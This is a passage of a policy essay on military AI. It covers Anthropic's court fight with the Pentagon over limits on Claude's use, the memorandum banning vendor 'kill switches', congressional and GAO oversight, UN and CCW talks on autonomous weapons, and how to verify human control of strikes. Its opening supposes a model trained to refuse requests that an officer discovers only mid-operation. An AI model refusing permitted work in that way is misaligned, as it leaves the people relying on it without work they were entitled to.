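Katsas was concerned about a real problem. A company can train a model to refuse certain requests without changing the contract, and an officer might find out only in the middle of an operation. But any company that trains a model can do this, including those that accepted the Pentagon's terms, and Anthropic had at least announced its limits in advance. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply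 chain label*.

Anthropic filed that request on 13 October. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reported that the government opposed it on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance. Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are thin evidence for a forecast. For now, military contractors can't use Claude in their work for the Pentagon, but the ruling doesn't bar other agencies from using it.

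Michael repeated the accusation on CNBC the day after Anthropic's shares began trading. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him saying that Anthropic's terms rule out "battlefield management applications" and "weapons development". That would be much broader than the two limits in the court record. He may have meant the company's general terms, but the negotiations failed over autonomous warfare and surveillance.

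Neither court considered how much human judgement a weapon needs. Even if Anthropic wins every remaining appeal, the Pentagon could still buy AI from a company that sets no such condition.

### What other suppliers accepted

Within hours of Anthropic's deadline, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, accepting use for all lawful purposes. It also published a clause under which the Pentagon will not use OpenAI's models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The clause is much weaker than Anthropic's limit because the Pentagon's directive doesn't require a person to control each strike. The Pentagon could also narrow the clause's effect by rewriting its own policy.

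Some OpenAI and Google employees who build these models wanted a firmer limit, and in March they filed, in their personal capacities, a brief supporting Anthropic.

Trump's Memorandum 11, issued in June, made it riskier for a supplier to resist. It requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on. Companies also must not be able to make material changes to the system without the government's knowledge and approval. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes this as a ban on "kill switches" and links it to the Anthropic dispute.

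A ban on kill switches is reasonable, because no navy wants a software company to be able to turn off its missile defences during an attack. It is less clear whether the clause covers a limit that exists only in a contract. Anthropic had no technical power to stop the Pentagon's version of Claude, so its two conditions arguably didn't give it a "capability to prevent use". The government could answer that ending the contract or suing over a breach would also prevent use. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a briefing for contractors, describes the memorandum more broadly, as aimed at companies that "wish to limit how the government uses their products".

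A second clause directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, including subcontractors. Agency heads may grant exceptions for up to a year. They must report each one to two of the president's assistants, but the clause doesn't require them to tell Congress. Breaking Defense noted that such exceptions could let the National Security Agency keep using Mythos, an Anthropic model that is especially good at finding weaknesses in software.

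The exception shows how much a supplier's power depends on being hard to replace. The White House also wants to reduce that power, and ordered agencies to bring in the most advanced models quickly from multiple vendors. One company's condition has little effect if its competitors will sell without it.

### Congress

LawAI, a legal research institute, lists the provision on waivers of senior review among the notable AI measures in the 2026 defence act. The reporting laws require the Pentagon to explain a waiver or a change to the directive, but it doesn't need permission for either. Hegseth could remove the directive's central clause as long as he gave the defence committees his reasons.

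The Senate Armed Services Committee's bill for fiscal 2027 would go further, because a future secretary would need Congress's consent to weaken a standard written into law. The bill would leave "appropriate" as open to interpretation as it is now, so officials could still decide that a two-hour search of the valley was acceptable. Its requirements that operators be able to supervise and stop a weapon would restrict officials more, because an inspector could check whether a weapon met them.

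The bill may not become law. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), the House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212 in July, while the Senate failed to open debate on its committee's version. Staff from the two armed services committees were negotiating a compromise in November. If Congress doesn't pass a final text before 3 January 2027, both bills expire and work starts again under new leaders.

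Those leaders will be Democrats, who won both chambers on 3 November. Adam Smith, who is in line to chair the House committee, has said that oversight of the Pentagon will be his side's top priority, with more public testimony and a revived investigations subcommittee. He could ask how many autonomous weapons have passed senior review, a figure the department has refused to give reporters. Legislation would be harder, because the Democrats would need Republican votes to reach the two-thirds majority in each chamber required to override a veto. By mid-November they had about 255 of the 435 House seats and 55 of the 100 Senate seats.

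Congress has more power over money, and it was already using that power before the election. A temporary funding law that runs to 11 December generally bars the Pentagon from starting new programmes. The House's budget resolution also allows the armed services committee only $60 billion of extra defence spending over ten years through reconciliation, compared with the $350 billion the administration wanted. The request for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group would take up most of the $60 billion. Budget limits affect how many drones the Pentagon can buy, not how the drones choose targets. But Congress could refuse to fund an autonomous weapon until officials certify that it meets a particular standard.

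Members of Congress need information to use any of these powers well, and Trump has made some of it harder to get. Crowell & Moring report that an executive order of 20 November requires federal contractors to notify the White House immediately of congressional requests about their work with the executive branch, and to follow instructions to withhold communications that officials consider privileged. If a committee asked Palantir for its correspondence with Central Command about targeting software, officials could tell the company to withhold the parts they consider privileged.

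### The auditors

The Government Accountability Office can question Pentagon staff without a contractor's help. Its report of 14 October on ten AI projects found that four were not in line with the department's responsible-AI tenets and that future monitoring of three was uncertain. Six of the ten officials it surveyed also said their teams had identified risks in using the system in an operational environment. A careful team should find risks, so that figure isn't alarming by itself. It would be if the same teams had no plan to monitor those risks in the field, but the published figures don't show whether they had one.

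The auditors recommended that the Pentagon define more clearly the responsibilities and meeting schedules of the office that oversees its AI rules, and address the staff shortage in its Responsible AI Division. The Pentagon agreed to both recommendations but had not carried them out by 22 October, though that was only eight days after publication. More telling, the auditors themselves doubted the Pentagon would fill the division's empty posts. NPR asked when the changes would happen but got no answer, KJZZ reported.

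Auditors can compare the department's conduct with its own promises, but they can't order it to keep them. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that even the tenets are "not a department instruction". Hegseth had said in January that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". A secretary who believes that may read the findings and conclude that the projects are going well enough, so the report is more useful to a committee that controls his budget.

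### A company, an administration or a legislature

The case for letting a company limit how the military uses its product is strongest when the company's reason is technical. Anthropic's engineers know more than any general about how Claude fails, and a manufacturer shouldn't have to sell its product for a use it considers unsafe. The case is weaker when the reason is political, because nobody elected Amodei, and a company now worth more than a trillion dollars could drop its conditions to please shareholders.

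A supplier could also use its terms to reduce human control. A drone maker that believed hesitation cost lives, for example, might refuse to sell unless officers gave up the power to call off its drones. Few of Anthropic's supporters would want the drone maker to dictate how the United States fights.

Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the administration's position. He objects to a critical supplier that "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". But he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, so the two sides disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. Declining to sell Claude for autonomous warfare didn't stop the Pentagon from using other software for it. It would be fair to call this a "veto" only if no other supplier could do the job, and Hegseth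 told Amodei that he had many to choose from.

Trump answered that such decisions belong to the commander-in-chief and the leaders he appoints. An elected president has a better claim than a company's chief executive to decide how the armed forces fight, and a commander can't pause during an operation to consult a supplier's lawyers. But voters can't judge an administration on reviews and waivers it keeps secret. The president also shares the decision with Congress, which has the constitutional power to fund the armed forces and make rules for them. The argument that elected people should decide therefore supports a statute at least as well as a directive.

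Congress also has drawbacks. It is slow, it knows less than the Pentagon about what the weapons can do, and many members have drone factories in their districts. It might pass a standard that campaigners find useless, since the Senate committee that wants human judgement in law also wants the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy. But even a weak law would have an advantage over a strong contract or directive, because members would have voted on it in public and neither a supplier nor a defence secretary could change it alone. Congress could have passed such a law at any time since 2012, but so far it has mostly asked for reports.

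## Could the three states accept a common rule?

If Congress wrote a standard of human judgement into law, that standard would bind only American forces. About 100 governments want binding international rules, but the United States, China and Russia disagree on most of the issues those rules would have to settle.

| Subject | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | A weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further operator intervention | "Unacceptable" weapons have five features, including that nobody can stop them and that they kill indiscriminately | A fully autonomous uncrewed system "other than ordnance" that works without any operator involvement |
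| Required human role | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Human control, with the ability to suspend the weapon at any time | Human control, by methods each state chooses |
| New treaty | Opposes binding rules | Would support one "when conditions are ripe" | Opposes one and relies on existing law |
| Public domestic procedure | A published directive with senior review, whose results are secret | No known counterpart to the directive | A 2022 concept, with no approving officials named in its UN papers |
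| UN vote, December 2025 | Against | Abstained | Against |

None of the three states clearly requires a person to approve each strike. All three could allow the swarm of fifty drones to search the valley for two hours, although the Pentagon would want senior review first and China would want an officer to be able to recall the drones. A common rule that permits the swarm should therefore be fairly easy to write, but all three would have to change their policies to accept one that forbids it.

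### Principles, a declaration and three summits

The CCW's parties, including all three states, adopted eleven guiding principles in 2019. They agreed that the law of war applies fully to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. Two years later, they could agree only to reaffirm those principles, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*, a German news report. The United States already preferred a non-binding text, and Russia didn't want to commit itself in advance.

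The principles don't specify what the responsible person must know or do. They allow the interaction between people and machines to take "various forms" at various stages of a weapon's life, which fits both the US argument for judgement before launch and Russia's list of optional controls. The three states could agree on responsibility because the wording let each keep its own practice.

In February 2023 the United States issued a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it revised that November. States that endorse the declaration promise measures much like those in the Pentagon's directive: legal reviews, senior oversight of the most consequential uses, training against automation bias, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by late 2024, but China and Russia had not.

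The declaration creates no legal duties and no body to check compliance, so a government can neglect it without formally withdrawing. No US withdrawal is publicly known, but the Trump administration's later decisions suggest that it puts little weight on such promises.

A separate series of summits on responsible military AI, known as REAIM, has also lost support among the major powers. The United States and China both endorsed a general call to action in The Hague in 2023. In Seoul in 2024, the United States endorsed a more detailed blueprint, but China did not. In February 2026, Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries at the summit in A Coruña, Spain, had signed its declaration, and that neither the United States nor China had. Russia, which objects to the whole process, endorsed none of the three texts.

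Even voluntary texts have become harder for the major powers to accept, although three summits are too few to establish a trend, and the US administration changed between the second and third.

### The votes in New York

The UN General Assembly has considered autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes on each resolution before the full Assembly does.

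| Vote | For, against, abstaining | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, November 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | For | Abstained | Against |
| Full Assembly, December 2023 | 152, 4, 11 | Neither against nor abstaining | Abstained | Against |
| Full Assembly, December 2024 | 166, 3, 15 | Neither against nor abstaining | Abstained | Against |
| Full Assembly, December 2025 | 164, 6, 7 | Against | Abstained | Against |

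In 2023, Russia objected that the resolution would undermine the CCW and its expert group, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. Russia also has a veto in the CCW. China abstained when the full Assembly voted that December, along with ten other states, including Iran, Israel and Türkiye (Human Rights Watch, 2024).

The United States opposed a treaty even before it voted against a UN resolution on autonomous weapons in 2025. Human Rights Watch described it in 2024 as one of a few states that "vigorously opposed" a mandate for negotiations. Because of this opposition, that year's resolution provided only for informal consultations in New York, and the United States did not vote against it. The 2025 resolution, which it did vote against, called on the CCW's parties to complete the elements of an instrument, in the UN's words,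 "with a view to future negotiations".

That phrase may have contributed to the US vote, but it can't fully explain it. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* shows that on the same day the United States also opposed a resolution on military AI that arranged informal exchanges in Geneva. Only Burundi, North Korea, Israel and Russia also voted against that resolution, and China neither opposed it nor abstained. The Trump administration seems to have been resisting UN work on military AI more generally. Even campaigners thought the autonomous-weapons text was weak. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) called it "a modest approach".

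In October 2026 the First Committee approved a stronger resolution, which the ICRC described as a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument, according to Anews. Five states voted against it, including Russia but not China. These votes aren't binding, and a state can support a resolution while opposing a treaty, as the United States did in 2023.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The CCW's expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, its chair told a preparatory meeting recorded by the United Nations. The report gave governments elements of a possible instrument to work from but left its legal status undecided. Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* reports that campaigners accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text.

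Support for negotiations had grown quickly. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft. A year later, Human Rights Watch (2026) counted 76 states, 70 of them parties to the CCW.

Before the Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, seven states proposed negotiations on binding rules: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. Khaama Press, citing Reuters, reported that about 100 countries wanted such rules soon, but that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan.

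The United States and Russia resisted in different ways. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* reports that the United States proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day by demanding that observers speak only at the end of the session, which no other state supported. The US plan would at least have produced a text on autonomous weapons, whereas Russia's demand delayed discussion of any text.

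China was less visible. The wire reports don't name it among the opponents, and it wasn't one of the seven sponsors. Its promise to support a treaty when conditions are ripe let it avoid a public fight with either side. China also had no need to use its own veto, because the United States and Russia were already objecting.

On 21 November the parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report. Some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate". Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports the chosen word as "develop", probably because it relays a French-language broadcaster. The expert group will write the instrument and recommend what legal force it should have. A binding protocol is one option.

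The parties had already used the verb in 2021, when they told the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In 2023 they asked it to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). They have now progressed to asking for the instrument itself.

The consensus reached at the Geneva talks is progress, though less than some official statements suggest. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) quotes the Swiss foreign ministry as calling it "a significant step forward", while campaigners complained of a "watered-down mandate". The United States accepted a much shorter timetable than it had proposed, but neither it nor Russia had to accept binding rules, and Russia can still block the finished text.

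Stop Killer Robots (2026) points out that Article 8 of the CCW also lets a majority of the parties convene a negotiating conference open to all states. That would take 65 of the 128 parties, so the 70 that supported negotiations in September would be enough if they all voted for a conference. Some might not, because they may hesitate to negotiate without the largest military powers.

Governments could also negotiate outside the CCW, as they did for anti-personnel mines in the 1990s. Supporters hope such a treaty would put pressure on the states that stay out. The mine treaty is mixed evidence for this, because the United States, China and Russia never joined it, and by late 2025 several of its members reportedly intended to leave. A treaty on autonomous weapons might restrain its members and make the weapons less acceptable, but it wouldn't bind the three states unless they joined.

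### Nuclear command

The three states come closest to agreement on nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was short and non-binding, but it identified a specific decision. No comparable statement exists for conventional weapons.

The statement covers the decision but may not cover the systems that inform it. Suppose early-warning software reports 200 incoming missiles and a president has ten minutes to respond. A human still decides, but if the software is wrong and the president has no independent information, human control may not prevent a mistaken war. In September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose job involved more than passing on the computer's messages, judged that a warning of American missiles was false, partly because it showed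 so few of them.

A resolution that Mexico proposed in 2025 dealt with this problem more directly by demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* gives the committee vote as 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The United States and Russia voted against it, but China did not.

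The United States may still have supported human control when it voted against the resolution. Britain and France also voted against it, although all three countries had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions. The resolution covered more than that promise, and it tied its demand to the eventual elimination of nuclear weapons, which nuclear powers may have disliked for reasons unrelated to human control.

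Russia has made no known public commitment equivalent to the American one. It also inherited Perimeter, a Soviet system designed to pass on a launch order if an attack killed the country's leaders. Most public accounts say officers in a bunker would still have to act, so Perimeter may not launch weapons without a person. But a promise to keep humans in control might force Russia to explain the system, or leave other governments wondering whether the promise covered Perimeter.

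The US commitment appears to have survived the policy changes of 2026, though with less support. Trump's Memorandum 11 repealed the 2024 national security memorandum, whose accompanying framework had prohibited AI uses that removed a human from critical steps in nuclear decisions. But the defence act for fiscal year 2025 includes a statement of policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. This statement is weaker than a prohibition, but a presidential memorandum can't repeal it because it is part of a statute.

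In September 2026, after Trump met Xi, the US government also announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China calls the latter an AI dialogue. The announcement did not set a standard for human judgement in weapons, and Russia is not part of the arrangement.

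The incident channel could be useful even without such a standard. If an American drone boat fired on a Chinese patrol because of a software fault, a quick explanation might stop the Chinese commander from treating the shot as a deliberate attack. But Chinese officials would have to believe the explanation, and they would have few ways to check whether a person had ordered the boat to fire.

### Checking who chose the target

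Human control of a weapon is unusually hard to verify. Inspectors under nuclear treaties could count missiles, which are large and difficult to hide. A loitering munition that waits for an operator's approval can be physically identical to one that attacks without approval. Even if an inspector confirmed that the approval step was in place, the owner could remove it later by changing the software.

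Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) notes that public information does not always establish how involved humans were in a particular attack. Reports also conflict on whether autonomous weapons are in use. In September, Agence France-Presse reported that countries were already using weapons *capable* of selecting and attacking targets without human intervention. In November, the German agency DPA cited experts who saw no evidence that fully autonomous lethal weapons were in use, while the Associated Press reported activists' claims that armed drones able to strike independently had been deployed in a few cases.

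The reports could all be accurate if the drones could choose targets themselves but operators were still making the choice. A treaty inspector would face the same difficulty, because proving that a weapon can choose targets doesn't prove that anyone used that capability.

Inspecting the hardware would help in some cases. A drone can't choose a vehicle by its appearance if it lacks the sensors or processor to recognise one. But little can be concluded when suitable parts are present, as the processor in Russia's V2U shows. Inspectors could also compare the software on a sample of drones with a version the government had declared. This would reveal undeclared changes only in those drones on that day. Inspectors would also first need to understand the declared version, and few armed forces would show a rival how their drones recognise tanks.

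Inspectors could learn more from records of individual strikes. Each control station could record when it proposed a target, who approved it and when the weapon fired, and seal the record so that any later changes could be detected. Suppose the log from an attack in the valley shows that one officer approved fifty strikes in 100 seconds. Inspectors would know that a person had approved every strike and had spent an average of two seconds on each. That would be better evidence of her judgement than a government's assurance that a human was in the loop.

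But a government could refuse to release the logs, or program the station to produce false approvals. If jamming cut the link and the drones destroyed themselves on impact, there might be no record from the last part of the flight. Logs would therefore work best between governments that wanted to reassure each other, or inside a country whose legislature could demand them.

States can also accept a ban without inspections. The CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers has no inspection system, and the United States, China and Russia have all joined it. But blinding lasers could do little that other weapons couldn't, and distinctive eye injuries among soldiers would be evidence of a violation. Autonomous drones are more useful, and the damage they cause may look the same as damage from a drone with an operator. The laser protocol is therefore a poor guide to whether the three states would give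 up a weapon they value.

### What they might agree on

A promise to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons in human hands is the best candidate for a common rule. The United States and China have already made this promise to each other, and Russia could make it without giving up any conventional weapons. The promise would be more valuable if it also required a person to check an attack warning against independent information before recommending a launch.

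The three states might also agree to ban weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. China has proposed banning a small class of them, and the United States and Russia accept that using such weapons would already be illegal. The main obstacle is Russia's objection to any new treaty. A non-binding text would be easier to agree on, but both it and China's proposed ban would change little.

Limits on the duration and area of an attack would be more useful. The US directive already requires a weapon to stay within the limits its commander and operator intended, and Russia includes such limits among its possible forms of control. China's papers emphasise the ability to stop a weapon, but its forces presumably want their drones to stay in the intended area too. A rule could require every state to set limits before launch and record them, without giving one figure for all weapons. Russia would then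 have to set limits it now treats as optional, and investigators could compare the recorded limits with where the weapon struck.

The three states would find it harder to accept a duty to keep every weapon recallable. This duty fits China's definition of an acceptable weapon but conflicts with the US and Russian interest in drones that keep working under jamming. A compromise could require a weapon that loses contact to abandon its attack unless it is defending against incoming missiles or drones. Armed forces that expect heavy jamming would object that this makes their drones useless when they need them. Because that objection is serious, this rule would be a better test of agreement than another statement about responsibility.

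The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would require the most from the three governments, since none has accepted it. They could begin with a temporary promise not to use such weapons in towns. Outsiders would still struggle to prove a violation, but soldiers and weapons designers would have a clear instruction, and a whistleblower could point to a definite breach.

The wording the experts produce by 2028 will be better evidence than the number of meetings they hold. If the United States and Russia let them draft a protocol with even one duty that either country doesn't already accept, a binding agreement will look much more likely. It would be a weaker sign if the United States stopped voting against the resolutions in New York, or if China voted in favour, because neither vote would change a weapon. The strongest evidence would be one of the three states cancelling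 a planned weapon, or adding an approval step to an existing one, because of a rule the other two had also accepted.
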